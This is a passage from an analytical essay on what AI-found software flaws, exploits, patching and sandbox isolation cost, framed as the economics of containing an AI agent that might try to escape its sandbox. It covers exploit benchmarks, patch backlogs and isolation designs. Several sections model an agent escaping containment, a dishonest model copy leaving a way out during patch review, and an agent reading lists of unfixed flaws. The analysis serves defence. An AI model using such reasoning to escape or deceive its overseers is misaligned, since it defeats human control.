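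Less than a quarter of the total, $82,000, went on AI models, and the rest paid for other computing. The contest required only proof that a flaw existed, usually a crash, not a working exploit.

### Smart contracts, where an exploit has a price

The value of a flaw in a smart contract is easier to measure in money than that of a crash in a test. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and transfers money by fixed rules, so a flaw can let an attacker take the money directly. Researchers can run the attack on a copy of the blockchain and measure the profit without touching anyone's funds.

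Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, tested six models on 36 incidents from 2021 to 2025 in which attackers had exploited smart contracts. Each model made two runs per incident and could test its exploit up to five times per run. OpenAI's o3-pro succeeded in 39 of its 72 runs, at an average cost of $3.59 per run, or $6.62 per success. Qwen3 MoE, one of the cheapest models, succeeded in 13 of its 72 runs, at about 3 cents per run, or roughly 17 cents per success. But it solved only 8 of the incidents, compared with 23 for o3-pro, so a low cost per success may only mean that a model solves the easy cases.

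*CyberChainBench* (2026) found little connection between price and performance among newer models. On writing exploits, DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6% at $0.37 per case, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3% at $4.45, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20.2% at $14.92. Defenders therefore can't assume that a cheap model is harmless.

### Why attackers break even at $6,000 and defenders at $60,000

The models in Gervais and Zhou's experiment started from contracts that had a flaw. In practice, both attackers and defenders must first find such a contract, and Gervais and Zhou model this as a race in which both sides scan every new contract with the same tool. Let ρ be the share of contracts with an exploitable flaw, V the money an exploit brings in, and c the cost of one scan. Each side wins half the races, so the attacker's expected profit per scan is

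ρV/2 − c.

The defender here is an outsider who reports the flaw for a bounty, which is a share b of the money at risk. The defender's expected profit per scan is

ρbV/2 − c.

Scanning becomes profitable for an attacker when the value of an exploit, V, reaches 2c/ρ, and for a defender when it reaches 2c/(bρ). If a scan costs $3 (c), one contract in 1,000 is vulnerable (ρ) and the bounty is 10% of the exploit's value (b), these thresholds are $6,000 and $60,000. A $100,000 exploit would pay for about 33,000 more scans, while the $10,000 bounty for the same flaw would pay for about 3,300.

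The tenfold difference comes entirely from the assumed bounty, because everything else is equal. With a 50% bounty, the defender would break even at $12,000. If the defender owns the contract and would lose all of V, the difference disappears, since preventing the theft is worth as much to the owner as committing it is to the thief. An owner who scans before release doesn't have to race anyone, so on the same assumptions scanning pays once the contract holds $3,000.

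A sandbox operator is in the owner's position because it bears much of the loss from an escape, and that loss may be far larger than the agent's gain. The finding that AI favours attackers tenfold therefore doesn't apply to containment, although it does suggest that outside bounty hunters will search too little.

The two thresholds are less certain than the ratio between them. Gervais and Zhou use $3 per scan, but their measured average for o3-pro was $3.59, which would raise the thresholds to about $7,200 and $72,000. They also assume that one side always finds the flaw, whereas o3-pro failed in almost half its runs. They leave out the cost of hardware and of the people who check each finding.

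Gervais and Zhou estimate that if o3-pro had started as soon as the flaw appeared, it would have produced an exploit before the real attack in 46.5% of cases. A day's delay cuts this to 27%, and a week's to 21%. The paper's abstract gives a steeper fall, from 86–89% to 6–21%, but the higher range includes runs that would finish in time whether or not they would succeed.

### Searching contracts with no known flaw

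Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured the cost of the whole search in a 2025 project with Anthropic. They first built a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Ten models, with eight attempts at each contract, together exploited 207 of them. Mythos Preview later exploited every contract it was tested on, according to Epoch AI.

They then ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaw, again in simulation. The runs cost $3,476, or $1.22 each, and produced two working exploits worth $3,694 in total. Including the failed runs, each exploit cost $1,738 on average and was worth $1,847, a profit of $109.

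Two in 2,849 is 0.07%, fairly close to the 0.1% that Gervais and Zhou assumed. If a rival had won half the races to exploit the flaws, the average income per flaw would have dropped to about $920, turning the profit into a loss of about $815 per flaw. In fact, an attacker exploited one of the two flaws four days after GPT-5 found it, and an anonymous volunteer rescued the money at risk from the other.

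Xiao and colleagues found no meaningful link between an exploit's complexity and the money it earned, which depended mainly on how much the contract held. An outside attacker therefore does best by scanning many contracts cheaply. Most of the $1,738 was spent on contracts where GPT-5 found nothing, and better filters could reduce that waste. A contained agent has only one target, its sandbox. It saves the cost of searching for a vulnerable target, but it can't switch to another if the sandbox has no usable flaw.

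### What a larger budget buys

More attempts raise the success rate, but each one usually adds less than the last. In Gervais and Zhou's experiment, o3-pro succeeded in 13.9% of runs with one test of its exploit, 37.5% with two and 54.2% with five. The fifth test added only 2.8 percentage points. A second run from scratch raised the number of incidents o3-pro solved from 18 to 23.

The best public tests of long attacks come from UK AISI. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulations, in which an agent must find its own way through a network of vulnerable machines. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview completed a simulation called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Extra computing helps most when the model is already good enough to use it. The strongest runs in these simulations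 use up to 100 million tokens, but the much older GPT-4o stopped making progress well before a limit of 10 million, so a bigger budget would have helped it little.

The blog Remote OpenClaw lists the price of Mythos Preview as $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. At those prices, a 100-million-token attempt would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discount for repeated text. If all ten attempts on Cooling Tower used that many tokens, each success cost between about $8,300 and $42,000. Agents read far more than they write, so the true figure is probably near the lower end or, with discounts, below it. A commenter in dgavey's Hacker News thread, *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, estimated the cost of a full takeover of the institute's other simulated network at around $10,000.

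A larger budget can raise both the success rate and the cost per success. Suppose increasing the budget tenfold raises the success rate from 30% to 50%, which would fit the logarithmic pattern that Marchand and colleagues found in escape tests. Each success then costs six times as much. An attacker with many possible victims would do better to make short attempts on all of them, but an agent with only one sandbox to break has more reason to keep going.

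### How fast the cost is falling

The table collects the main measurements. The figures for finding flaws, writing exploits and completing whole attacks aren't comparable with one another.

| Model and task | Budget | Successes | Cost per success | Includes failed runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro, exploiting contracts that have a flaw | $3.59 per run on average | 39 of 72 runs | $6.62 | Yes |
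| GPT-5, exploiting contracts with no known flaw | $3,476 in total | 2 of 2,849 runs | $1,738 | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, finding flaws in OpenBSD | Under $20,000 in total | Several dozen flaws | About $500 | Yes |
| Mythos Preview, exploiting known Linux flaws | No total published | More than half of 40 | Under $1,000 and under $2,000 in two chosen cases | No |
| Seven DARPA finalists, finding flaws | $359,000 in total | 72 distinct flaws | About $5,000 | Yes |
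| Mythos Preview, completing Cooling Tower | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | 3 of 10 attempts | Roughly $8,300 or more before discounts | Yes |

The costs in the two smart-contract rows differ by a factor of about 260, mostly because o3-pro started with contracts that had a flaw and GPT-5 did not.

Trends over time can be seen only where different models did the same task. Xiao and colleagues compared four generations of Claude models and found that the median number of tokens per successful exploit fell by 70.2%, so the same computing budget produced about 3.4 times as many exploits as six months earlier. The security firm MindFort reports a similar gain on ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing for a browser component. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol matched Mythos Preview on that test with about a third of the output tokens.

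Prices have fallen too. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices for the new model starting at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of what Mythos Preview cost. If Mythos 5.2 needs the same number of tokens as Mythos Preview, the $20,000 search of OpenBSD would now cost about $6,400.

Other comparisons show no decline in cost. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that each success with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about the same as with GPT-5.5 or slightly more. Success rates remained low on Irregular's hardest tests, which involve current, widely used systems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber* lists the specialised security model at $12.50 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million read.

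The cost of an exploit that models can already write probably falls about threefold every six months, or roughly tenfold a year. This estimate is rough because most of the comparisons count tokens instead of dollars. For exploits at the edge of a model's ability, a single release can lower the cost far more. Mythos Preview had about 90 times as many successes as Opus 4.6 on the Firefox test. Even if each attempt had cost ten times as much, the cost per success would have fallen by about 90%.

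If the cost does fall tenfold a year, the defence needed for deterrence in the race model grows tenfold a year, unless repair also gets faster.

### Where the tests mislead

Flaws that researchers choose or plant may be easier to exploit than those an agent would meet in practice. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that the best agent scored 61.1% on a curated set of smart-contract tasks, but that none of 110 attempts on 22 real incidents succeeded. This seems to conflict with Gervais and Zhou's 54%, which also came from real incidents. The tests used different tools and defined success differently, which probably explains part of the gap. Some models may also have seen the older incidents in training. Gervais and Zhou found signs of memorisation in only a few cases, but just five of their incidents happened after o3-pro's training data ended.

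Direct tests of sandboxes have the same limitation. Marchand and colleagues planted the weaknesses in SandboxEscapeBench, their set of escape tasks, so the success rates are more informative about badly configured containers than about well-built ones. Trail of Bits, by contrast, used real software in its August 2026 exercise. GPT-5.6-Cyber searched for about 12 hours to find one of its escapes from the ordinary virtual machine, and it failed to escape from Firecracker, a microVM.

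Many tests also remove defences that a real attacker would face. The Firefox test ran without the browser's own sandbox, and ExploitGym, a benchmark in Epoch AI's index, switches off standard protections. UK AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an intrusion, and an agent loses no points for setting off alarms. A monitored sandbox could stop some of the attacks that succeed in these tests, but only if someone acts on the alarms in time, which is harder when an attack takes minutes.

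Published costs often leave out human work. Anthropic paid professional security contractors to check the model's reports before sending them to software makers, and its researchers spent several days verifying and writing up the two Linux exploits. The published model costs include none of this work. Leaving it out makes defence look cheaper than it is, but hardly affects the estimate of what an exploit would cost a contained agent, which doesn't need to write a report or convince a maintainer.

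A test that counts refusals as failures can make a model look less skilled than it is, because it measures willingness as well as skill. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses some requests that could serve either attack or defence, even without the guardrails around it, and that it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less often. It is unclear whether training a model to refuse such requests would also restrain an agent that starts looking for a way to escape during an ordinary task.

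## What it costs to fix flaws once they are found

After a defender finds a flaw, the agent can still use it until people or programs have confirmed that it is real, written a fix, checked that the fix works without breaking anything else, and installed it on every affected machine. In the race model, κ therefore has to cover all of this work as well as the search.

### The price of an accepted fix

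*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) follows a flaw from candidate report to accepted fix. A candidate report is a model's suspicion that a security flaw exists. Validation means reproducing the flaw and checking that nobody has reported it before. Impact assessment then establishes whether an attacker could use it. Someone then prepares a fix with tests and an explanation, and the software's maintainers review and release it.

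Their formula for an accepted fix leaves out impact assessment, which a defender can skip by fixing everything. Suppose generating N candidates costs G in total, and a share p of them are genuine. Staff cost w per hour, and they need h₁ hours to validate a candidate, h₂ to prepare a fix and h₃ to review it. Each accepted fix then costs

G/(Np) + w × (h₁/p + h₂ + h₃).

Dividing h₁ by p accounts for the time spent on candidates that turn out to be wrong.

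For example, a model generates 1,000 candidate flaws for $10,000, and 20% of them are real. Validating each candidate takes one hour, preparing a fix takes eight hours and reviewing it takes four, all at $150 an hour.

| Stage | Total cost | Cost per accepted fix |
|---|---|---|
| Generating 1,000 candidates | $10,000 | $50 |
| Validating them | $150,000 | $750 |
| Preparing 200 fixes | $240,000 | $1,200 |
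| Reviewing 200 fixes | $120,000 | $600 |
| Total | $520,000 | $2,600 |

Cutting the cost of generating candidate flaws to a tenth would lower the cost of a fix by less than 2%, to $2,555. Halving the review time would save $300 per fix, more than six times as much. A model that generated candidates for free would raise the cost of a fix to $3,300 if only 10% of them were genuine, because staff would have to check ten candidates for every real flaw.

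The 20% in the example is close to an early result from Mozilla's Firefox browser, where Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports in two weeks, 22 of which described security flaws. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that validation would have cost between $255 and $2,545 per flaw if each report took between half an hour and two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. They assumed these figures because neither Mozilla nor Anthropic published the hours its staff worked.

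Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs from this work, so most of the other 90 reports described real bugs that didn't threaten security. Fixing those may have made Firefox better, but it would do little to help a defender contain an agent.

### How Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in a month

Firefox shows that a well-staffed project can fix many bugs quickly. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits Mythos Preview with finding 271 of these, which were fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Outsiders reported another 41 of the 423. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models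 and a third by other methods.

Over 100 people contributed code to the effort, and others sorted reports, tested fixes and managed releases. If each fix took twelve hours to prepare and review, as in the example, the 423 fixes would take about 5,100 hours and cost roughly $760,000. Twelve hours may be too low, because a hundred people working full time for a month would put in about 16,000 hours, or 38 per fix. Mozilla also postponed other work, and its *The zero-days are numbered* warns other teams that they may have to "reprioritize everything else".

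Validation, by contrast, became much easier. Mozilla built a system in which the model writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug and discards any it can't reproduce. A Mozilla engineer told TechRadar that the resulting reports contain "almost no false positives". Mozilla also rarely builds exploits to find out whether a flaw is usable. It treats certain kinds of memory error as serious and fixes them, which avoids most of the work of assessing their impact.

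Some of the savings came from work done years earlier. Researchers had reported several escapes from Firefox's sandbox that relied on the same weakness, and Mozilla changed the design to block them all instead of fixing each one. The models' logs later recorded many failed attempts to escape this way. If one such change takes 60 hours and prevents ten flaws that would each have taken 12 hours to fix, it halves the labour.

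Mozilla makes the strongest case for the defenders. Attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months of expert work finding a single bug, while automated tools missed many bugs that people could find. Now that models can find those bugs cheaply, a determined team can catch up, because "the defects are finite". An elite human researcher could have found every bug that Mozilla had seen Mythos Preview find, but Mozilla warned that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand.

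Three months later, in July, Mozilla's security advisory for Firefox 153 (2026) credited outside researchers with finding several more high-impact flaws, including a sandbox escape. These could be old flaws that the models missed or new ones in recent code. Mozilla had said in May that it had not yet found every hidden bug, and it planned to have models check new code as programmers submit it.

### The backlog in open-source software

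Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Later counts cover flaws of every severity. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, saved that day's totals from Anthropic's public dashboard, and Anthropic (2026) gives the latest totals.

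| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Anthropic was reporting about 650 flaws a month and maintainers were patching about 100. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. Some of the reports are wrong or describe flaws that maintainers will never fix, so the real backlog is smaller.

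In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the usual 90-day period for a fix, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and many projects are overloaded. The 90-day period no longer explains much. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws still had no known patch more than five months later.

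Reports also wait for human review before they reach maintainers. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Less than four weeks later, there were about 9,000 more candidates, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 candidates by then, but only 1,862 of those had reached maintainers through this process. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 reports without independent review, sometimes because maintainers asked for them.

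VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, gives a lower count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, 15 more than in September. Over the same two months, the dashboard's total of fixed flaws rose from 421 to 629. The ledger probably lags behind the repairs because Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. On either count, most of the reported flaws have no known fix.

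Neither count includes flaws that companies find and fix privately. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that Anthropic's figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The public data therefore covers the part of the programme where repair is likely to be slowest.

Waiting also wastes work, because other people may find the same flaws first. VulnCheck gives this as the reason that duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. If it is right, the overlap is more than a fifth of the ledger's entries, far higher than RAND found in its collection of secret exploits. However, some duplicates may be flaws that Claude models found twice.

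### What counts as a genuine flaw

Anthropic reports that 94.2% of the reviewed candidates were valid. That figure counts every real bug that the security firms confirmed, including those that someone had already reported and those that the maintainer considers unimportant. The cost formula depends on the share that leads to an accepted security fix, which is lower. Using 94.2% instead would reduce the validation cost from $750 to about $160 per fix, which is too low.

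The difference can be large. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports that Anthropic sent without human review. They confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected the other 19. This 24% confirmation rate is much closer to the example's 20% than to 94%. However, a single heavily audited project may not be typical, and some of the rejected reports may have described ordinary bugs.

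Models also overrate how serious flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, of the findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. If maintainers prepare and review a fix before discovering that a flaw was overrated, the cost of each serious fix in the example almost doubles, to about $5,100.

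### The time between a patch and its installation

Anthropic says maintainers need two weeks on average to write a patch for a serious flaw that Mythos Preview has found. Users then have to install the patch. According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, as covered by CyberScoop, the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days. The more than 13,000 organisations studied had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of known exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. CPO Magazine (2026) notes that the data ends in October 2025, so the new AI models cannot have caused the decline.

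Attackers are often faster than that. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that first showed evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23.4% of them on or before the day the flaw was published, down from 28.9% in 2025. The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 to 80 days. US government guidance now calls for patching within as little as three days in the most dangerous cases.

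Attacks have not yet risen as fast as the number of newly found flaws. Attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly as many as in earlier years, although the number of published flaws grew by 45% over the previous six months. They had used 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI help, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. Garrity concludes that the effect of AI discovery has so far been "real but modest".

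These figures are not very reassuring for containment, because criminals often prefer stolen passwords and ignore most flaws, while an agent has only its sandbox to attack. In Anthropic's published examples, Mythos Preview turned known Linux flaws into working exploits in less than a day each. A defender who installs patches after 43 days would therefore give such an agent about six weeks to use a publicly documented flaw.

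An AI company can shorten this delay on its own machines by installing patches faster. If a patch takes two weeks to write and 43 days to install, the flaw stays open for 57 days after its discovery. Installing the patch in three days reduces that to 17 days, 14 of which are spent writing it. Faster installation leaves less time for testing, so the company needs a quick way to undo a patch that breaks something.

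### Who repairs the parts of a sandbox

Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, who can't hire more staff when reports arrive faster. Pesoli and colleagues explain that even a false report takes a lot of work, because the maintainer may have to read unfamiliar code, find out which versions are affected, and try to reproduce the problem before rejecting it. Many maintainers do this on nights and weekends. Several told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

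Companies fix flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers do. Anthropic's Claude Security tool helped business customers patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers were patching about 100 of the reported flaws a month. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies being able to change their own code without going through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The comparison is rough, because the customers' flaws may have been easier to fix.

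Large companies pay people to work on the core parts of a sandbox, such as the Linux kernel, Firecracker and runc, a program that starts containers. Anthropic's dashboard includes flaws in all three. But services that connect the sandbox to the outside, such as a package server, can depend on many small libraries whose maintainers have little time. Flaws in programs that run only inside the sandbox matter less, because the agent can already run code there.

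Anthropic's newer scanning service may widen the gap between these projects. The company's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says that the service sends reports without human review and suits projects that can already keep up with serious flaws, but that many projects are overwhelmed. The projects least able to handle reports therefore have the most reason not to join, even if their software contains more undiscovered flaws.

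Pesoli and colleagues propose that companies that depend on open-source software should pay for generation, validation and preparation themselves. In the example, maintainers who receive all 1,000 raw candidates need 3,400 hours to produce 200 fixes, or 17 hours per fix. If a company sends finished fixes with tests, the maintainers need 800 hours, or four per fix. The same volunteers could then accept more than four times as many fixes in the same time. Pesoli and colleagues suggest judging such programmes by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time instead of by the number of flaws found.

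An AI company can also patch its own copy of open-source software without waiting for the maintainers, because the licence allows it. It then has to reapply the patch to every later update until the maintainers accept it. This is probably affordable for a small number of sandbox parts. All 200 fixes in the example cost $520,000, about a quarter of the $2 million containment budget in the first section's example. Finding enough people who know the code well may be a larger problem than the cost.

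### Which parts of κ fall as models improve

The cost of deterrence stops rising only if κ falls as fast as the agent's skill rises. In the next table, κ is assumed to be proportional to the price of an accepted fix, and the example's stages become cheaper one after another. The last column shows how much the cost of deterrence increases if the agent meanwhile becomes ten times more skilled.

| Improvement, added to those above it | Cost per accepted fix | Increase in the cost of deterrence |
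|---|---|---|
| None | $2,600 | 10 times |
| Generation costs a tenth as much | $2,555 | 9.8 times |
| 90% of candidates are genuine | $1,968 | 7.6 times |
| AI drafts fixes, and a person spends one hour on each | $918 | 3.5 times |
| Review takes one hour instead of four | $468 | 1.8 times |

These figures leave out the computing cost of drafting fixes, which is probably small compared with the cost of the labour it replaces. Better models have clearly cut the cost of generation. They also cut the cost of validation when they can test whether a suspected flaw is real, as at Mozilla. The later stages matter more, but there is less evidence about them.

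AI is starting to reduce the cost of preparing a fix. Claude Security finds flaws and proposes patches, and Google uses its Gemini models to repair flaws in Chrome. Still, the Firefox engineers wrote after their April effort that "every bug requires care and attention to properly fix". Neither Mozilla nor Anthropic has published how many hours a fix takes with and without AI help, so the one hour in the table is a guess.

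Review is harder to automate. *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (Montenegro, 2026) argues that AI learned to attack first because it is easy to check whether an exploit works, so a model can try thousands of times without a person watching. Showing that a system is safe may require considering every route an attacker could take. Montenegro expects better models to widen the gap between attack and defense about as often as they narrow it.

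This objection applies only partly to patches. Once a model has written a test that triggers a flaw, anyone can rerun it after the patch to see whether it still does, which is as easy as testing an exploit. It is harder to tell whether a slightly different attack still works or whether the patch has broken something users need. Pesoli and colleagues give the example of a hundred fixes that each change how a program behaves. A reviewer can understand one of them quickly but may lose track of their combined effect.

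A second model could do much of this review, and an organisation that controls all the affected code may accept more risk than a public project would. But Pesoli and colleagues think no one yet knows how to trust a highly automated system's account of its own changes. This is especially awkward for a sandbox, because if the model that approves a patch is a copy of the agent inside, the two are likely to overlook the same mistakes, and a dishonest copy could leave a way out on purpose.

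Even if each fix costs the same at first, κ can jump once reviewers have no time left. Ten reviewers who each have 20 hours a week can approve 50 fixes a week at four hours each. Up to that limit, another fix costs $2,600. Beyond it, the defender must train new reviewers, take experienced people off other work, or accept less careful review. If finding flaws becomes cheaper, the defender reaches the limit sooner, and any further flaws found only lengthen the queue. The defender must also keep any list of unfixed sandbox flaws away from the agent, which could otherwise read the list instead of searching for the flaws itself.

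## What stronger isolation costs in money and usefulness

A defender who can't repair flaws fast enough can instead expose fewer of them to the agent. Stronger isolation usually does this by giving the agent less code to attack, but it also slows some tasks and makes others impossible. For most agents, the slowdown is minor, and the significant loss is the work they can no longer do.

### Containers and a second kernel

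Programs in a container use the host's kernel directly, through system calls, which are requests to open a file, start a program or send data. Linux has about 350 of them. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) reports that Docker, a popular container tool, blocks 44 by default. That leaves about 300 calls through which an agent might reach a kernel flaw.

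An agent loses almost nothing by running in a container. Ordinary Linux software runs unchanged. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a simple system call took 0.29 microseconds in a container and 0.22 outside one. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses containers for most of its agents' programming tasks. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company runs these containers inside a virtual machine, so an agent that breaks out of its container is still confined to the virtual machine, although it may be able to reach other agents' containers there.

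Google's gVisor puts a second, application-level kernel, called the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry handles most system calls itself. In late 2019 it supported 237 of them and needed only 53 from the host, according to Anjali and colleagues. To escape, an agent would have to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host that it could reach through those 53 calls. Anthropic uses gVisor for the code that Claude runs in claude.ai.

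The second kernel makes some operations much slower. In measurements that are now seven years old, Young and colleagues found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, large downloads 2.8 times as long, and opening a file on the host 216 times as long. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports an overhead of 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new connection and 20–40% for reading a file from start to finish. The delay hardly matters there, because the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond.

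How much isolation slows an agent depends on how long its tools run between the model's responses. If the model takes two seconds to choose an action that runs for 0.2 seconds, doubling the action's time lengthens the whole step by 9%. If the action is a ten-minute software build, doubling its time adds ten minutes. gVisor's *Performance Guide* notes that intercepting system calls mainly slows programs that make many of them. *Sandlock* (2026) says that gVisor can also cause compatibility problems for build tools, which programming agents use constantly.

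### Full and minimal virtual machines

An agent in a virtual machine can take over its entire operating system and still not reach the host. To get out, it needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in the simulated disks and network cards. In *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications*, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report that the common combination of KVM and QEMU has over a million lines of code, while Firecracker, which they built, has about 50,000. They achieved much of this reduction by leaving out the start-up firmware, the standard system for attaching devices, and USB, video and audio devices.

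Firecracker starts in about a tenth of a second and adds about 3 MB of memory per machine, compared with 131 MB for QEMU. Amazon designed it for very small jobs. A server with 384 GB of memory could hold about 3,000 jobs of 128 MB each with no overhead, 2,900 with Firecracker, and 1,500 with QEMU. An agent's sandbox is usually larger. In a 4 GB sandbox, QEMU's overhead is only about 3%, so the best reason to choose a microVM such as Firecracker for an agent is its smaller attack surface.

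Firecracker's main performance weakness in 2020 was disk access. It managed about 13,000 operations a second on hardware capable of more than 340,000. It also can't run everything, and DeepSeek uses full virtual machines for Android and for work that needs graphics.

| Method | System calls open to the host | Host kernel lines used in tests | Extra memory per sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | All but 44 of about 350 | 90,595 | Not measured |
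| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 | About 15 MB by design |
| Full virtual machine (QEMU) | Up to 270 | Not measured | 131 MB |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | 36 | 77,392 | 3 MB |

The line counts come from Anjali and colleagues, who ran the same four kinds of simple workload on each system and recorded which parts of the host's kernel ran. gVisor allows far fewer system calls than a container but used as much kernel code. Firecracker used 15% less than a container but 23% more than the same programs without isolation, because virtualization needs kernel code of its own. Allowing fewer system calls therefore doesn't guarantee that less kernel code runs. The counts are only a rough indication of security, because an attacker may reach code that normal work never uses. Firecracker has still done well in tests so far, including the Trail of Bits exercise.

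### The price of a microVM

DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server. It could pack them this tightly because about 90% of the sandboxes used no more than 5% of the processing power they had requested. Agents spend much of their time waiting for the model, but their files and programs stay in memory. MicroVMs also waste some memory, for instance by keeping a second copy of data the host already holds.

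One of DeepSeek's installations runs up to 380,000 sandboxes at once. At those densities, it would need about 119 servers if they were all containers and 475 if they were all microVMs. If a server costs $20,000 a year, including power and maintenance, the annual bill would be $2.4 million for containers and $9.5 million for microVMs, or about $6 and $25 for each of the 380,000 sandboxes. The fourfold difference is only a rough measure of what isolation costs, because Huang and colleagues describe the densities as observed operating points, not limits, and the two kinds of sandbox do different work.

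An extra $19 a year per sandbox is trivial for most companies. Even at DeepSeek's scale, $7 million is probably small compared with the cost of the processors that run the models. Putting a skilled agent in a plain container to save on servers is therefore a poor bargain, unless the work can't run in a microVM.

### What a virtual machine doesn't filter

A virtual machine keeps the agent away from the host's kernel, but it doesn't restrict which websites the agent can contact. In *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (July 2026), Red Hat tested this with two attacks, one that tried to send confidential data over the network and another that exploited a flaw in the Linux kernel.

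| Protection | Data theft over the network | Kernel exploit |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM only | Data leaked | Blocked |
| Network and file rules only | Blocked | Host compromised |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

The rules came from OpenShell, Nvidia's software for running agents under restrictions. The test shows that the two layers stop different attacks, and that paying for a stronger virtual machine won't make up for missing network rules. It can't show how often real agents would get through, because Red Hat sells the virtual machine product and chose one attack to suit each layer.

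The program that enforces the rules also has to withstand attacks by the agent. If the two share a kernel, a kernel exploit may disable the program. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the program in its own virtual machine, and the processor's hardware isolates the two machines from each other and from the host. The agent's only ways out are a file connection and a network connection, both leading to the enforcing program's machine. Even if the agent takes over its whole operating system, it can't change the rules or rewrite the log.

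On a small development board, this design slowed file access and short messages by less than 15% but cut network bandwidth by half or more. The lost bandwidth matters little for an agent that mostly reads text and edits code. The defender must still trust the processor, its firmware and everything in the second machine. The design also doesn't stop the agent from misusing a service that the rules allow it to contact.

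### Boundaries that replace approvals

Isolation can offset part of its cost by reducing how often users have to approve an agent's actions. At first, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask the user before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, Anthropic noticed that users were tired of approving requests. It then added a sandbox that lets the agent change files inside the project without asking, and requests fell by 84%, as the first section mentioned.

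Suppose a programmer answers 100 approval requests a day, spending ten seconds on each. Cutting those requests by 84% saves 14 minutes a day, or 56 hours over 240 working days. At $100 an hour, that is worth $5,600 a year, more than 200 times the microVM's $25 cost. The saving disappears if the boundary is so tight that the agent keeps requesting exceptions, because the programmer has to approve each one.

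The right boundary also depends on who would otherwise approve the agent's actions. Programmers can usually tell what a command will do. In Anthropic's data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often when it goes off course. Cowork is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge commands, so Anthropic chose a virtual machine with a fixed boundary. The agent sees only the folders the user has shared, and passwords stay outside the virtual machine. In the original design, nothing outside the virtual machine could authorize a command to run without isolation.

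Cowork connects to other software through small programs called tool servers, some of which have to reach a database or another program on the user's computer. Anthropic therefore later moved the locally installed tool servers out of the virtual machine and left administrators to decide which to allow. The agent can do more as a result, but the virtual machine no longer isolates those tools.

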